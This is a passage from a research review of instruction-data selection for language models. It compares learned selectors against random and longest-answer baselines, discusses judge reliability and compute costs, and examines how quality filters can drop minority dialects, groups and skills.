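The judge should come from a different model family from both the selector and the models that wrote the data pool. Researchers should also check it against human verdicts, including ties, on the kinds of requests they are testing. Norman and colleagues report that judges matched human choices on MT-Bench 79% to 85% of the time, but that Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of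 (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The percentages leave out requests that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. When Soumik counted ties, five judges matched human choices only 58% to 66% of the time, before any correction for chance. Ties are common when two models differ only in their training subset, so the lower figures are the relevant ones here.

Human raters should not know which model wrote which answer or be the people who labelled the selector's training data. At least two should rate each pair of answers separately, so researchers can report how often they agree. Some should judge without the labelling guidelines, to show whether the gain extends to people who were never taught to look for the qualities the guidelines describe.

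Researchers should report both raw and length-controlled win rates, along with each model's average answer length, and give the two answers being compared the same formatting. Given Lamparth's findings, it also makes sense to measure the trained models' stated confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Tests with checkable answers should cover the skills in the data pool, including any whose examples the selector tends to discard.

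Repeating the judging helps, but a consistent judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in Norman's study, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, but it also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Researchers also need to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare against several random subsets, because a stable verdict on one pair of models doesn't show whether the next pair would give the same result. If results vary as much as they did in CaR's human evaluation, reducing the margin of error on a winning score to 0.05 would take about 700 requests instead of 80.

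## Whether selectors beat random and longest-response baselines

A selected subset may beat the whole pool even if the selector adds nothing, because long training on mediocre answers can make almost any small subset look good by comparison. Comparing the selected subset with a random baseline tests whether the selector helped.

Another simple baseline keeps the examples with the longest answers, which requires no labels or scorer. It is an especially useful check on selectors that learn from human preferences, because the people who supplied those preferences tended to favour fuller answers. If sorting by length works as well as the learned selector, the preference labels have added little.

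### More than sixty configurations on LLaMA 7B

Diddee and Ippolito applied four selectors to four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, 196,000 pairs from WizardLM, and 88,000 from FLAN, a collection of academic tasks. They trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, in more than 60 configurations. The selectors were AlpaGasus's ratings, DEITA, answer length (keeping the longest), and IFD (Instruction-Following Difficulty). IFD divides the model's loss on an answer with the request by its loss on the same answer without it. It keeps the pairs with the highest ratios, where the request helps the model least in predicting the answer.

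On AlpacaEval, each selector's model was compared directly with models trained on random subsets, using length-controlled win rates. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection. The comparison used 300 of the 805 requests, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, and some of the other selectors' losses may be ties. DEITA's advantage shrank by nearly 15% when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000.

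DEITA is the only one of the four with scorers trained for the purpose, so its result is the most encouraging here for learned selectors. But those scorers were trained on ChatGPT's rankings, not human ones, and DEITA also skips examples that resemble ones it has already chosen. Skipping similar examples improved on random selection by itself in the developers' tests, so the scorers may not account for all of DEITA's gain.

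A small pilot would have been a poor guide to which selector to use, because IFD did best on Dolly at 5,000 examples and worst at 10,000. The rankings also depended on the test. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on IFEval and on an average of seven benchmarks.

Diddee and Ippolito also drew "strict random" subsets after removing every example that any selector had put in its top 10,000. These subsets did worse than everything else in most tests, which suggests that the selectors find something of value. However, the remaining examples include none of a pool's 10,000 longest answers, and this alone might explain the result. The procedure can't have worked as described for large subsets of Dolly, where removing even one selector's choices leaves only about 5,000 examples. The researchers also appear to have averaged the strict and ordinary random runs in at least some results,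 which would make random selection look worse than it is.

### Pools of a million examples

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, a different team from the one behind LESS, moved to pools closer in size to those that developers use. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has about 440,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The team left out methods that need a stronger model as a scorer, such as DEITA, because of the cost. They tested LESS, IFD and four others, each choosing 10,000 examples, and drew five random subsets for comparison. The scores are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following:

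| Model and pool | Five random subsets | Six selectors | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 57.0 to 59.3 | 54.0 to 59.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6 to 54.0 | 47.6 to 53.5 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 to 60.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 52.8 to 54.4 | 51.2 to 54.6 | 54.6 |

Xia and colleagues report that no selector was significantly better than random, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. But their test could easily have missed a real improvement. It appears to pool scores from benchmarks whose averages range from about 35 to above 80, so a selector that raised every score by two points would hardly change the ranking.

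Counting how often selectors beat or lose to all five random subsets is more informative. A selector that is no better or worse than random has a one-in-six chance of beating all five and the same chance of losing to all five. Six selectors in four settings give 24 results, so chance alone should produce about four of each. Five results beat every random subset, and ten lost to every one. The results aren't independent, because selectors in the same setting are compared with the same five subsets, but they suggest that these selectors hurt more often than they helped.

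A single random subset is also an unreliable baseline. The standard deviation across random subsets was between 0.5 and 0.9 points, depending on the setting. At the upper end, two random subsets could easily differ by two points, so a selector's two-point lead over one of them may be due to chance.

Some of the failures have specific causes. LESS needs examples of the skill the developer wants, but the team gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool, which defeated most of its purpose. IFD favoured very short requests, averaging 42 tokens on OpenHermes. Choosing the highest-loss examples within clusters instead of across the whole pool raised the average score by 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 4.9 on Llama 3, but only into the range of the random subsets. None of the four selectors the team combined with clustering beat the best random subset.

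Pandia and colleagues got similar results with five scores that favour difficult examples. On their three multiple-choice datasets, random selection often matched or beat the best of these scores. They then took a sample of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied mixture for training chatbots, and tuned OLMo 2 7B on parts of the sample. Tuning on the 1% of examples where the model's confidence varied most gave a score of 7.5% on the reasoning test BBH, compared with 47.4% for a random 1%. The same method reached 49.7% with 5% of the sample, so the 500 unusual examples in the 1% subset were apparently too few to teach the model how to answer such questions.

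Their own selector, which spreads its choices across clusters to improve coverage, beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons on this mixture, tied in one and lost in three. The gains on MMLU were small but consistent, at 0.2 to 1.4 points. On code, its results ranged from 4.7 points below random selection to 3.8 points above.

### Selecting for a known target

Methods that start with examples of the target task beat random selection most clearly. Ivison and colleagues tested one called RDS+, which uses the hidden states (the lists of numbers computed internally for each token) of the model they were about to train. RDS+ averages these into one list per example, giving later tokens more weight, and measures how similar each example in the data pool is to a few dozen or a few hundred target examples. It then cycles through the target examples, taking the most similar remaining pool example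 for each, until it has selected the set number of examples.

In the main experiment, each method chose a separate set of 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, and the team trained a separate copy of Llama 2 7B on each set. They did this with a pool of 5.8 million examples and with a random 200,000 of them:

| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
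| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too costly to run |
| Similarity, NV embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool gives a selector more good examples to choose from, but choosing 10,000 means taking the top 0.17% of it, compared with the top 5% of the smaller pool. If a score is only loosely related to training value, the most extreme examples may be mostly oddities, which would explain why selecting by highest loss and by IFD got worse with the larger pool. RDS+ can more easily find close matches to the target in a larger pool. About two-thirds of its lead over balanced random selection came from two tasks, AlpacaEval and school mathematics.

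The study didn't test any scorer trained on human preferences, and it also left out AlpaGasus and DEITA. The failures it found therefore don't show that preference-based selectors would fail at this scale.

The team also chose single sets of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. RDS+ averaged 50.9, balanced random selection 47.5 and plain random selection 44.5. Tülu 2, a mixture assembled by hand, averaged 49.5. IFD had the lowest average, 35.7, but would have ranked first if the team had used only AlpacaEval, which relies on an LLM judge. It scored 57.4 there, compared with 45.6 for RDS+. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, IFD scored only 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection.

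In a further test, the team replaced the task examples with difficult chat requests from Arena Hard. With Llama 2, this worked almost as well, averaging 50.4. With Llama 3.1 8B and a newer pool, it gave the best AlpacaEval score, 84.5, but averaged only 67.3 overall, compared with about 74.7 for random selection and 76.1 for the usual version of RDS+. Choosing data to match chat requests made the model better at chat but much less accurate on questions with short, definite answers.

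### How the advantage shrinks with more data

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separated two decisions that earlier methods had combined: how to represent each example, and how to choose examples once the distances between them are known. They trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five tasks, with three training runs per setting.

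LESS gradients combined with Ivison's round-robin selection across target examples gave the best results on three tasks. RDS+ was best on mathematics, and random selection was competitive on code at larger budgets. In general, targeted selection helped most with small budgets, and random selection caught up as budgets grew. RDS+ and ordinary embeddings matched or beat LESS when the team switched the data pool to Dolci Instruct. In some settings, even the strongest methods did no better than the model before tuning, a comparison that many earlier studies leave out.

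Nayak and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why random selection catches up. It puts an upper limit on how much worse a random subset can do than the subset closest to the target examples. The main part of this limit that depends on the budget *B* is proportional to

B^(−1/d)

where *d* is the number of dimensions used to represent each example. Their LESS representations have 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces this term by only about 0.04%. If the data really varied in only 10 dimensions, the reduction would be 26%. The authors point out that the effective number may be much lower than 8,192. The proof also assumes a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks don't generally have, and an upper limit can fall without the actual gap falling.

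A simpler explanation, which doesn't need the theorem, is that a pool contains a limited number of close matches to a target, so with a larger budget the selector has to include weaker ones. When the budget equals the size of the pool, every method selects the same examples.

### The longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model's in 28.3%. The model tuned on the longest answers also beat models trained on the full Alpaca dataset and on the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT had rated highest. ChatGPT had rated most of the long pairs only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them.

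This result is awkward for AlpaGasus, but the longest-answer baseline didn't win every comparison. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers had a win rate of 3.16% against GPT-4 Turbo, and the model trained on the examples ChatGPT rated highest had 2.69%, a difference of about four of the 805 requests. With Llama 2 13B, ChatGPT's selection was slightly ahead, at 4.87% against 4.80%. It also led on WizardLM's data with the 7B model, and on MT-Bench with Mistral 7B.

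The obvious objection is that GPT-4 favours long answers, and Zhao and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- The LIMA model's answers were about as long as those of the model trained on the longest Alpaca answers, but GPT-4 liked them less.
- When the team stopped the rival models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, they still lost. This test is unfair to the rivals, because a model that has finished its answer and has to keep writing will probably ramble.
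- With Mistral 7B, they matched lengths by asking for more paragraphs or fewer words. The model trained on the whole pool then averaged 197 tokens and the one trained on the longest answers 184, and the judges still preferred the latter. This is a better test, since both models could end their answers naturally.
- Doubling the maximum answer length made their best model's answers over a third longer on average, but its win rate fell by 0.05 points. This is weak evidence, because the change only affects answers that had reached the old limit, and these may be mostly repetitive.
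- In 425 human comparisons with the whole-pool model, people preferred the model trained on the longest answers 71.0% of the time. The team had told them to ignore length, though it is hard to know how well people can do so.

These tests make it unlikely that the judges were rewarding length alone, but they don't rule out a preference for the detail and structure that long training answers teach. The team regards its evidence as conclusive partly because the models did not get worse on tests of factual knowledge. On those tests, however, models trained on the longest answers and models trained on the answers ChatGPT preferred did about equally well, each scoring roughly a point above the untuned model.

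The main comparisons didn't include a random 1,000 pairs. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, which did include random subsets and corrected for length, the longest answers did not consistently beat the random subsets. Xia and colleagues tested a variant that chooses by length within clusters, using tests with definite answers. With Llama 3, it averaged 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, better than every random subset and every other selector they tried. With Qwen2, it averaged 58.2 and 58.6, which is no better than random. Length therefore seems to partly indicate training value, at least for some models, but it isn't a reliable substitute for quality.

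As with Align2LLaVA, rewriting improved results more than selection did. Training on the 1,000 longest answers instead of the whole pool raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 2.74% to 3.16%. Having GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite those answers raised it further, to 6.00%.

### Coding agents and image data

Recent work on coding agents offers better news for selection. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, started with recorded sessions in which an AI agent had successfully fixed a software problem. They chose 1,024 sessions in several ways, tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on each set, and measured how many problems it solved in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

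| Training sessions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Lowest structural score | 21.8% |
| Highest structural score | 27.6% |
| Highest structural score, lengths matched to random | 27.0% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

The structural score, TQS, is a fixed formula applied to the session's log. It measures, for example, whether the agent's search narrows over time, whether its actions match its stated intentions, and whether it tries something different after an error. When the high-scoring sessions were matched in length to the random ones, 2.2 points of the 2.8-point gain remained, so length explains only a small part of it. TQS also agrees fairly well with human judgement. Software engineering students who didn't know the scores preferred the higher-scoring session in 78.7% of the pairs where their verdict didn't depend on which session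 they saw first.

GPT-4o's selection led random selection by 3.6 points, or 18 problems. If the two results were independent, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points. It is probably smaller because both models attempted the same problems, but the team trained each model only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs. The result is promising but inconclusive. It makes it plausible that a selector can help even after a test has removed every failed example, because successful sessions still differ a lot in how sensibly the agent worked.

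*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined over 200 public image datasets into 24 million examples and used Qwen models to rate every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. In its experiments, keeping the full breadth of the data worked better than filtering aggressively by these ratings.

The ratings may explain this. For formatting, 97.2% of the questions and answers scored 4 or 5, so filtering on that rating would remove little. Two other ratings, for whether a question needs the image and how well it corresponds to the image, tended to move in opposite directions, so requiring high scores on both would exclude whole kinds of task. Mathematics scored lower on all four qualities, so strict cut-offs would probably have removed a disproportionate amount of it.

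### What selection costs

Diddee and Ippolito estimated what it would cost to rent computers, or pay for ChatGPT, to score each pool, and compared this with training LLaMA 7B on everything:

| Pool | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
| Alpaca | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
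| WizardLM | $50.00 | $130.00 | $427.00 | $216.00 |

On Alpaca, choosing data with DEITA cost more than twice as much as training on the whole pool. AlpaGasus would save only 17 cents, since training on its 9,229 pairs would cost about $2.77 and bring the total, including selection, to $15.43. On WizardLM, scoring the pool with DEITA and then training on 10,000 examples would cost about $141, compared with $216 for training on the whole pool.

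These figures depend heavily on software. DEITA's scoring step took 2 minutes per thousand examples with a fast inference program and 120 minutes without it. Standard estimates of computation suggest that even the faster version was inefficient. Reading a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it once, so reading a pool once should take about a ninth of the computation of three training passes. For Alpaca, that would be about 13 minutes, but at the rate Diddee and Ippolito measured, just embedding the pool with a 7B model took about 104 minutes.

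With CaR's 2-cent scoring and the training prices above, the total for Alpaca would be about 33 cents instead of $15.60. But at an assumed $200 a day, the 129 person-days of expert work behind CaR's labels would cost $25,800, and recovering that would take about 1,700 training runs on Alpaca. Larger models or pools would require fewer runs if the scorer still worked on them, but it didn't work on the cleaner Alpaca-GPT4 pool.

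Selection can be worth the computation at a larger scale. Ivison and colleagues trained for two passes, so by the same arithmetic, scoring 5.8 million examples takes as much computation as training on about 970,000. Scoring them all to choose only 10,000 would be wasteful unless developers reuse the scores. The team found that RDS+ became more compute-efficient than random selection at about 326,000 selected examples, when its average score was already within 0.1 points of the result from training on all 5.8 million.

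Other methods become impractical as pools grow. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days on eight high-end graphics processors to run one selector on a million examples, and abandoned another that would have taken over 2,000 hours on forty of them. The coding sessions average about 27,000 tokens, and Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's judgements at $2,750 for the 38,382 sessions short enough to use. Their own formula could score all 258,134 sessions for 10 to 20 cents.

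### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in how noisy the pools are. When nearly all the answers in a pool are good, random selection gives almost the same quality as a scorer, with no scoring needed. This fits DEITA's smaller gains on its better pool and the failure of aggressive filtering on *FineVision*.

Selectors can also beat random selection by correcting an imbalance among data sources. When Ivison's team chose 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ beat plain random selection by 6.4 points, but randomly drawing equal numbers from each source accounted for 3.0 of those points. On the newer pool, balancing the sources made no real difference. A selector tested only against plain random selection may therefore get credit for balancing the sources, which developers can do without a scorer.

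Selection tends to improve results most when the budget is only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, but that is also when scoring the pool takes the most compute relative to training. Selectors that ignore coverage are also risky at very small budgets, as the collapse on BBH shows.

The biggest difference is whether the selector is given information about the data's intended use. RDS+ was given examples of each test task, and it gained far more than methods that selected for general quality or difficulty. Selectors based on human preferences fall somewhere in between, because they target the kind of answer that labellers liked rather than a particular task. The results with Arena Hard and IFD suggest that such selectors could beat random selection when an LLM judge compares the answers but still do worse than it on mathematics or reading comprehension.

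That is only a prediction, because none of these independent comparisons includes CaR, Align2LLaVA or any other selector trained on human preference labels. A direct test for text would compare CaR's choices with at least five random subsets, with random subsets balanced across clusters, and with subsets of the same average answer length, on both a noisy pool and a clean one. At Diddee and Ippolito's prices, training LLaMA 7B on 1,000 Alpaca pairs costs about 30 cents, so the training for this test would cost less than one run on the whole pool.

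## Useful and minority cases that filtering removes

A filter can raise a model's average score and still make the model worse for some users. It may remove examples of a skill, such as short mathematical answers, examples from particular groups of people, or answers that most labellers dislike but a minority would choose. Most direct evidence from instruction data concerns skills. The evidence on groups of people comes largely from related filters, and there is very little on minority judgements.

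### Code and short mathematics

The clearest count comes from AlpaGasus. Chen and colleagues searched Alpaca for the names of programming languages and identified 718 coding examples. Their filter kept 85 of these (11.8%), compared with 17.7% of the whole pool. At the overall rate, about 127 would have survived. The shortfall is about four standard errors, too large to put down to chance.

Whether losing coding examples did any harm is less clear. Chen's team blame the loss for their 7B model not beating Alpaca at coding when GPT-4 compared the two. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests, the model trained on filtered data solved 12.20% and the full-data model 11.69%, a difference of less than one problem.

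MMLU scores fell after filtering, from 40.86 to 38.78 for the 7B model and from 47.89 to 46.12 for the 13B model. Models trained on random subsets of the same size scored even lower, at 36.93 and 44.98, so the drop probably came from the smaller amount of data and not from ChatGPT's selection of examples.

*Safactory* (2025), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports a loss in mathematics. For each of nine scorers, the team selected 9,000 Alpaca pairs by taking the highest-rated ones from each cluster in proportion to its size, then tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. One scorer, Ask-LLM, asks a language model whether an example is high quality. The model trained on its selection got an overall score of 14.5, compared with 18.1 for the model trained on the full data. The team attributes the lower score to Ask-LLM's preference for long, natural conversation, which led it to drop most of the concise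 mathematical examples.

The team calculated these two scores by rescaling the results on each of three benchmarks (AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and the school mathematics test GSM8K) so that the worst method got 0 and the best got 100, then averaging the three. Both models were therefore near the bottom of the range. A gap of 3.6 in the average could come from a single benchmark on which the two models differed by about a tenth of the distance between the best and worst methods. On AlpacaEval, where the published figures imply a range of roughly 15 points, that would be one or two points, which could easily be noise.

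The explanation also needs evidence that mathematics survived at a lower rate than the rest of the pool, since a selector that keeps only 17% would drop most mathematics examples even if it treated them like any others. The team don't report that rate. The cluster quotas should have kept 17% of any cluster that contained only mathematics. Short calculations could still have been dropped more often in mixed clusters, where answers consisting of a single number are ranked against paragraphs of explanation. This is plausible because so many scorers favour longer answers, but it is unproven.

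### Photographs taken by blind people

Align2LLaVA lost to the full-data model on VizWiz, whose photographs and questions both come from blind people, a group that standard image collections barely cover. Huang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Machine-written training examples | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
| 14,000, selected and rewritten | 45.6 | 51.5 |
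| Random 14,000 | 44.5 | Not reported |

Cutting the data at random lowered the 7B model's score by 2.6 points, and selection with rewriting recovered 1.1 of those points. The smaller amount of data may therefore explain the whole loss, and the selector may have helped. The 13B model lost 2.4 points, but there is no way to tell why without a random baseline.

The pool contained only machine-written questions about ordinary photographs, so the filter can't have removed blind people's own questions. Any harm it did to blind users may have come from removing examples in which a model admits that it can't tell. Blind users need that response because they can't check a picture's framing or focus, so the photograph often doesn't show the answer. The labelling guidelines required questions that the image could definitely answer, and a selector that learned this rule would tend to discard such examples.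 This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by scoring the answerable and unanswerable VizWiz questions separately.

### Whose writing related filters keep

The most detailed counts by social group come from filters for pretraining data. These counts are indirect evidence, because such filters usually compare a text with a reference collection instead of learning from preference labels. But they show how a general idea of quality can favour some people's writing.

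In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a simple classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web text. They applied it to articles from American high school newspapers and compared the average scores of 968 schools. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

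Each effect was modest, but together they add up. A doubling of local home values, for instance, went with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. The published coefficients imply a gap of about 7 points between two schools if one's area has a share of rural residents 50 points lower, a share of adults with degrees 30 points higher, and home values four times as high. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter was not simply detecting wealth. Length also had a large effect. Among opinion articles, roughly doubling the word count raised the score by about 9 points.

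The filter also failed to measure what most readers would call quality. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources, and its scores for English-language exam essays depended much more on the essay question than on the examiners' marks.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and English-language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites, using the sites' "about" pages to find out who had made them. Five quality filters gave somewhat lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, partly because it misread names of people, places and products as foreign text. Running a language detector over an instruction pool before scoring it could therefore remove English requests from regions such as Eastern Asia.

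However, Lucy's team also found that the filters generally kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, which they had not expected, and that a country's filter scores had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. The topic of a page often affected filtering more than who wrote it, especially with the quality classifiers. Much of the loss of pages from some occupations may therefore be due to their topics. For example, one filter removed pages about home inspection at more than three times the average rate.

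*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined a filter that keeps the 30% of image–text pairs with the highest CLIP scores, the same kind of score that Huang's team used for comparison. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Material from most non-Western countries also passed less often. Face-recognition software found 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but even a small difference noticeably changes the mix when a filter removes most of the pool.

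Hong and colleagues inferred these groups from keywords and software, which make mistakes. Images that CLIP associated with Black people passed more often than those it associated with white people, and images it associated with Asian people passed least often, so the pattern was not a general bias against minorities.

### Reward models and African American Language

Tests of reward models are more directly relevant, since a selector can use a reward model to score data. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted all the text into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. Every model ranked the answers less accurately after the conversion, by four percentage points on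 average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

The team also compared the scores of the two versions of each answer. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. These are standard deviations of the score differences between paired versions, so they don't show how far a dialect example would fall in the ranking of a whole pool.

The results were very different for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets with mainstream translations, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no clear preference. The converted text may have scored low partly because it sounded unnatural, since students who spoke the dialect had rated text converted with some of the same rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The tweets are also an imperfect test, because the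 models scored them without any accompanying request. A better test for selectors would use real requests from speakers of the dialect and answers those speakers had judged.

Language models that rate examples directly may have a similar problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that all ten models tested linked African American English to more negative descriptions of a person in a roommate scenario, and nine did so in a neighbour scenario. This does not show that such associations lower the rating of an instruction pair. *Task--Specificity Score* (2026), which describes a selector that uses a language model's probabilities, recommends checking for this problem because the model may assign higher probabilities to some dialects and writing styles than to others.

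The loss would matter even if nobody wanted the model to write in the dialect. Tuning trains the model to produce only the answer, so a request in African American Language with an answer in mainstream English teaches it to understand the dialect without training it to write in the dialect. A scorer such as CaR's, which reads the request and answer as one text, could reject this pair because of the request alone. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models did worse on questions in non-standard English, and it suggests limited training data as a possible cause. If that is right, removing such requests would widen the gap.

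How much dialect a filter can remove depends on how much the pool contains. Alpaca probably contains little, because one language model generated most of its requests. Pools of real conversations, such as WildChat, contain far more.

### When a minority wants a different answer

Even if a filter keeps every group's requests, it can remove the answers some people prefer. Suppose 80% of people want a full explanation when they ask how to rename a file, and 20% want only the command. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the explanation's score should be higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A selector that keeps only the higher-scoring answer will choose the explanation for every such request, so the training data will never contain the command-only answer that 20% of people wanted.

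If 80% of labels favor an explanation and 20% favor the command, a selector could instead keep each answer in those proportions. But the 20% may not come from a minority who consistently prefer the command. The labels would look the same if everyone wanted explanations and chose the command by mistake a fifth of the time. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they record who gave each label and have each person judge several similar cases. With one label per comparison, most methods treat disagreement as noise. DS2 corrects a model's ratings by replacing those that disagree with the ratings of similar examples, and correcting human ratings this way would discard even more of the disagreement.

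The closest evidence on reward models concerns opinions rather than tastes in how to answer a question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the views that reward models favour on controversial topics with those of different demographic groups. The models matched several groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Prompting a model to take a particular group's point of view was not enough to fix this. Reward models could match minority tastes in ordinary answers better or worse than they match opinions on controversial topics.

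### Counting what survives

An audit can detect the loss of a group's examples before training. It compares the group's retention rate, the share of its examples that the filter keeps, with the rate for the rest of the pool.

Take a made-up pool of 10,000 examples, 500 of which come from one group. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, but that the group's average is half a standard deviation lower. The selector ranks all the examples together and keeps the top ones:

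| Share of pool kept | Group examples kept | Number at an equal rate | Group's retention rate | Others' retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 159 | 250 | 32% | 51% |
| 30% | 79 | 150 | 16% | 31% |
| 10% | 20 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| 2% | 3 | 10 | 0.6% | 2.1% |

The third row follows from a cut-off 1.263 standard deviations above the average of the 9,500 other examples. About 10.3% of them, or 981, lie above it. The same cut-off is 1.763 standard deviations above the group's own average, and only 3.9% of the group's 500 examples, or 19 or 20, lie above it. Together they fill the 1,000 places.

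A stricter filter puts a group that tends to score lower at a greater disadvantage. When the selector keeps half the pool, other examples are 1.6 times as likely to survive as those in the group, and when it keeps 2%, they are almost four times as likely. CaR kept about 2% of Alpaca, so even a small bias in its scorer could have removed nearly all examples of some kinds.

The number of survivors is a poor measure when the filter is this strict. A filter that treated the group equally would keep ten of its examples on average, but chance would often make that seven or thirteen. Comparing average scores across the whole pool is much more sensitive because it uses all 500 examples. The gap of half a standard deviation would be about eleven times its standard error.

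Auditors also need to identify which examples belong to the group, which is often the hardest part. A search can find programming languages by name, but usually not dialects or disabilities. If only half the examples an automatic classifier picks out belong to the group, a gap of 0.5 will look like a gap of about 0.25.

When a scorer gives one group's examples lower scores, the scorer may be biased or the examples may contain more mistakes. To tell which, a study needs people who know the group's language or subject to judge a sample without seeing the scores. If they rate the group's examples as highly as the others, the scorer is biased. If they rate them lower, the pool needs better examples of that kind, which a different cut-off won't supply.

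### Why average results hide the loss

Suppose the same group makes up 5% of a model's users, and filtering lowers the share of their requests that the model answers well from 60% to 40%. If filtering raises that share by two points for everyone else, the overall average still rises by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 points. A test set that doesn't include the group would show the full two-point gain. In a set of 80 requests, such as Vicuna's, about four would come from the group, too few to measure the drop reliably.

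Averages hide losses of skills in the same way. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, built a selector, BIDS, that uses the same kind of gradients as LESS. They selected 15% of a large collection of reasoning problems and tuned Llama 3 8B on it for four epochs. The full-data model in this table trained for one:

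| Benchmark | Skill | Full data | BIDS, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 52.6 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | Code | 53.6 | 53.0 |
| BBH | Logic | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| GSM-Plus | School mathematics | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 27.9 | 26.9 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 17.5 | 23.4 |
| Average | | 46.9 | 47.1 |

The subset beat the full data on average, as Dai's team report, but only because of its gain on IFEval. It lost on five of the seven benchmarks, and without IFEval it averages 51.0, against 51.8 for the full data. The loss in mathematics is larger if both models train for four epochs. The full-data model then reaches 32.3 on MATH, 5.4 points ahead of BIDS, so the unfiltered data would have been much better for training a mathematics tutor.

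The same experiments suggest that a learned quality scorer doesn't always hurt math performance. Selecting data with DEITA gave a MATH score 1.7 points below random selection at 15% of the pool, but 0.5 points above it at 10%. A pool of mostly reasoning problems may contain few conversational examples for the scorer to rank higher.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a quota. In the made-up pool, keeping the top 10% of each group separately gives the smaller group 50 places instead of 20. If the scores are accurate, the quota lowers the subset's average quality by less than 0.01 standard deviations, because only 30 of the 1,000 selected examples change and the ones removed were close to the cut-off. If the scorer has mistakenly given the smaller group low scores, true average quality rises by about the same amount.

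To set quotas for minority groups, someone has to decide which groups count and then identify their members, which may mean inferring race or disability from private conversations. Groups also overlap. Small groups need a minimum number of examples instead of a proportional share, since a group with 0.1% of the pool would get only one example in a selected set of 1,000. Quotas by topic won't protect a dialect whose speakers ask about the same topics as everyone else.

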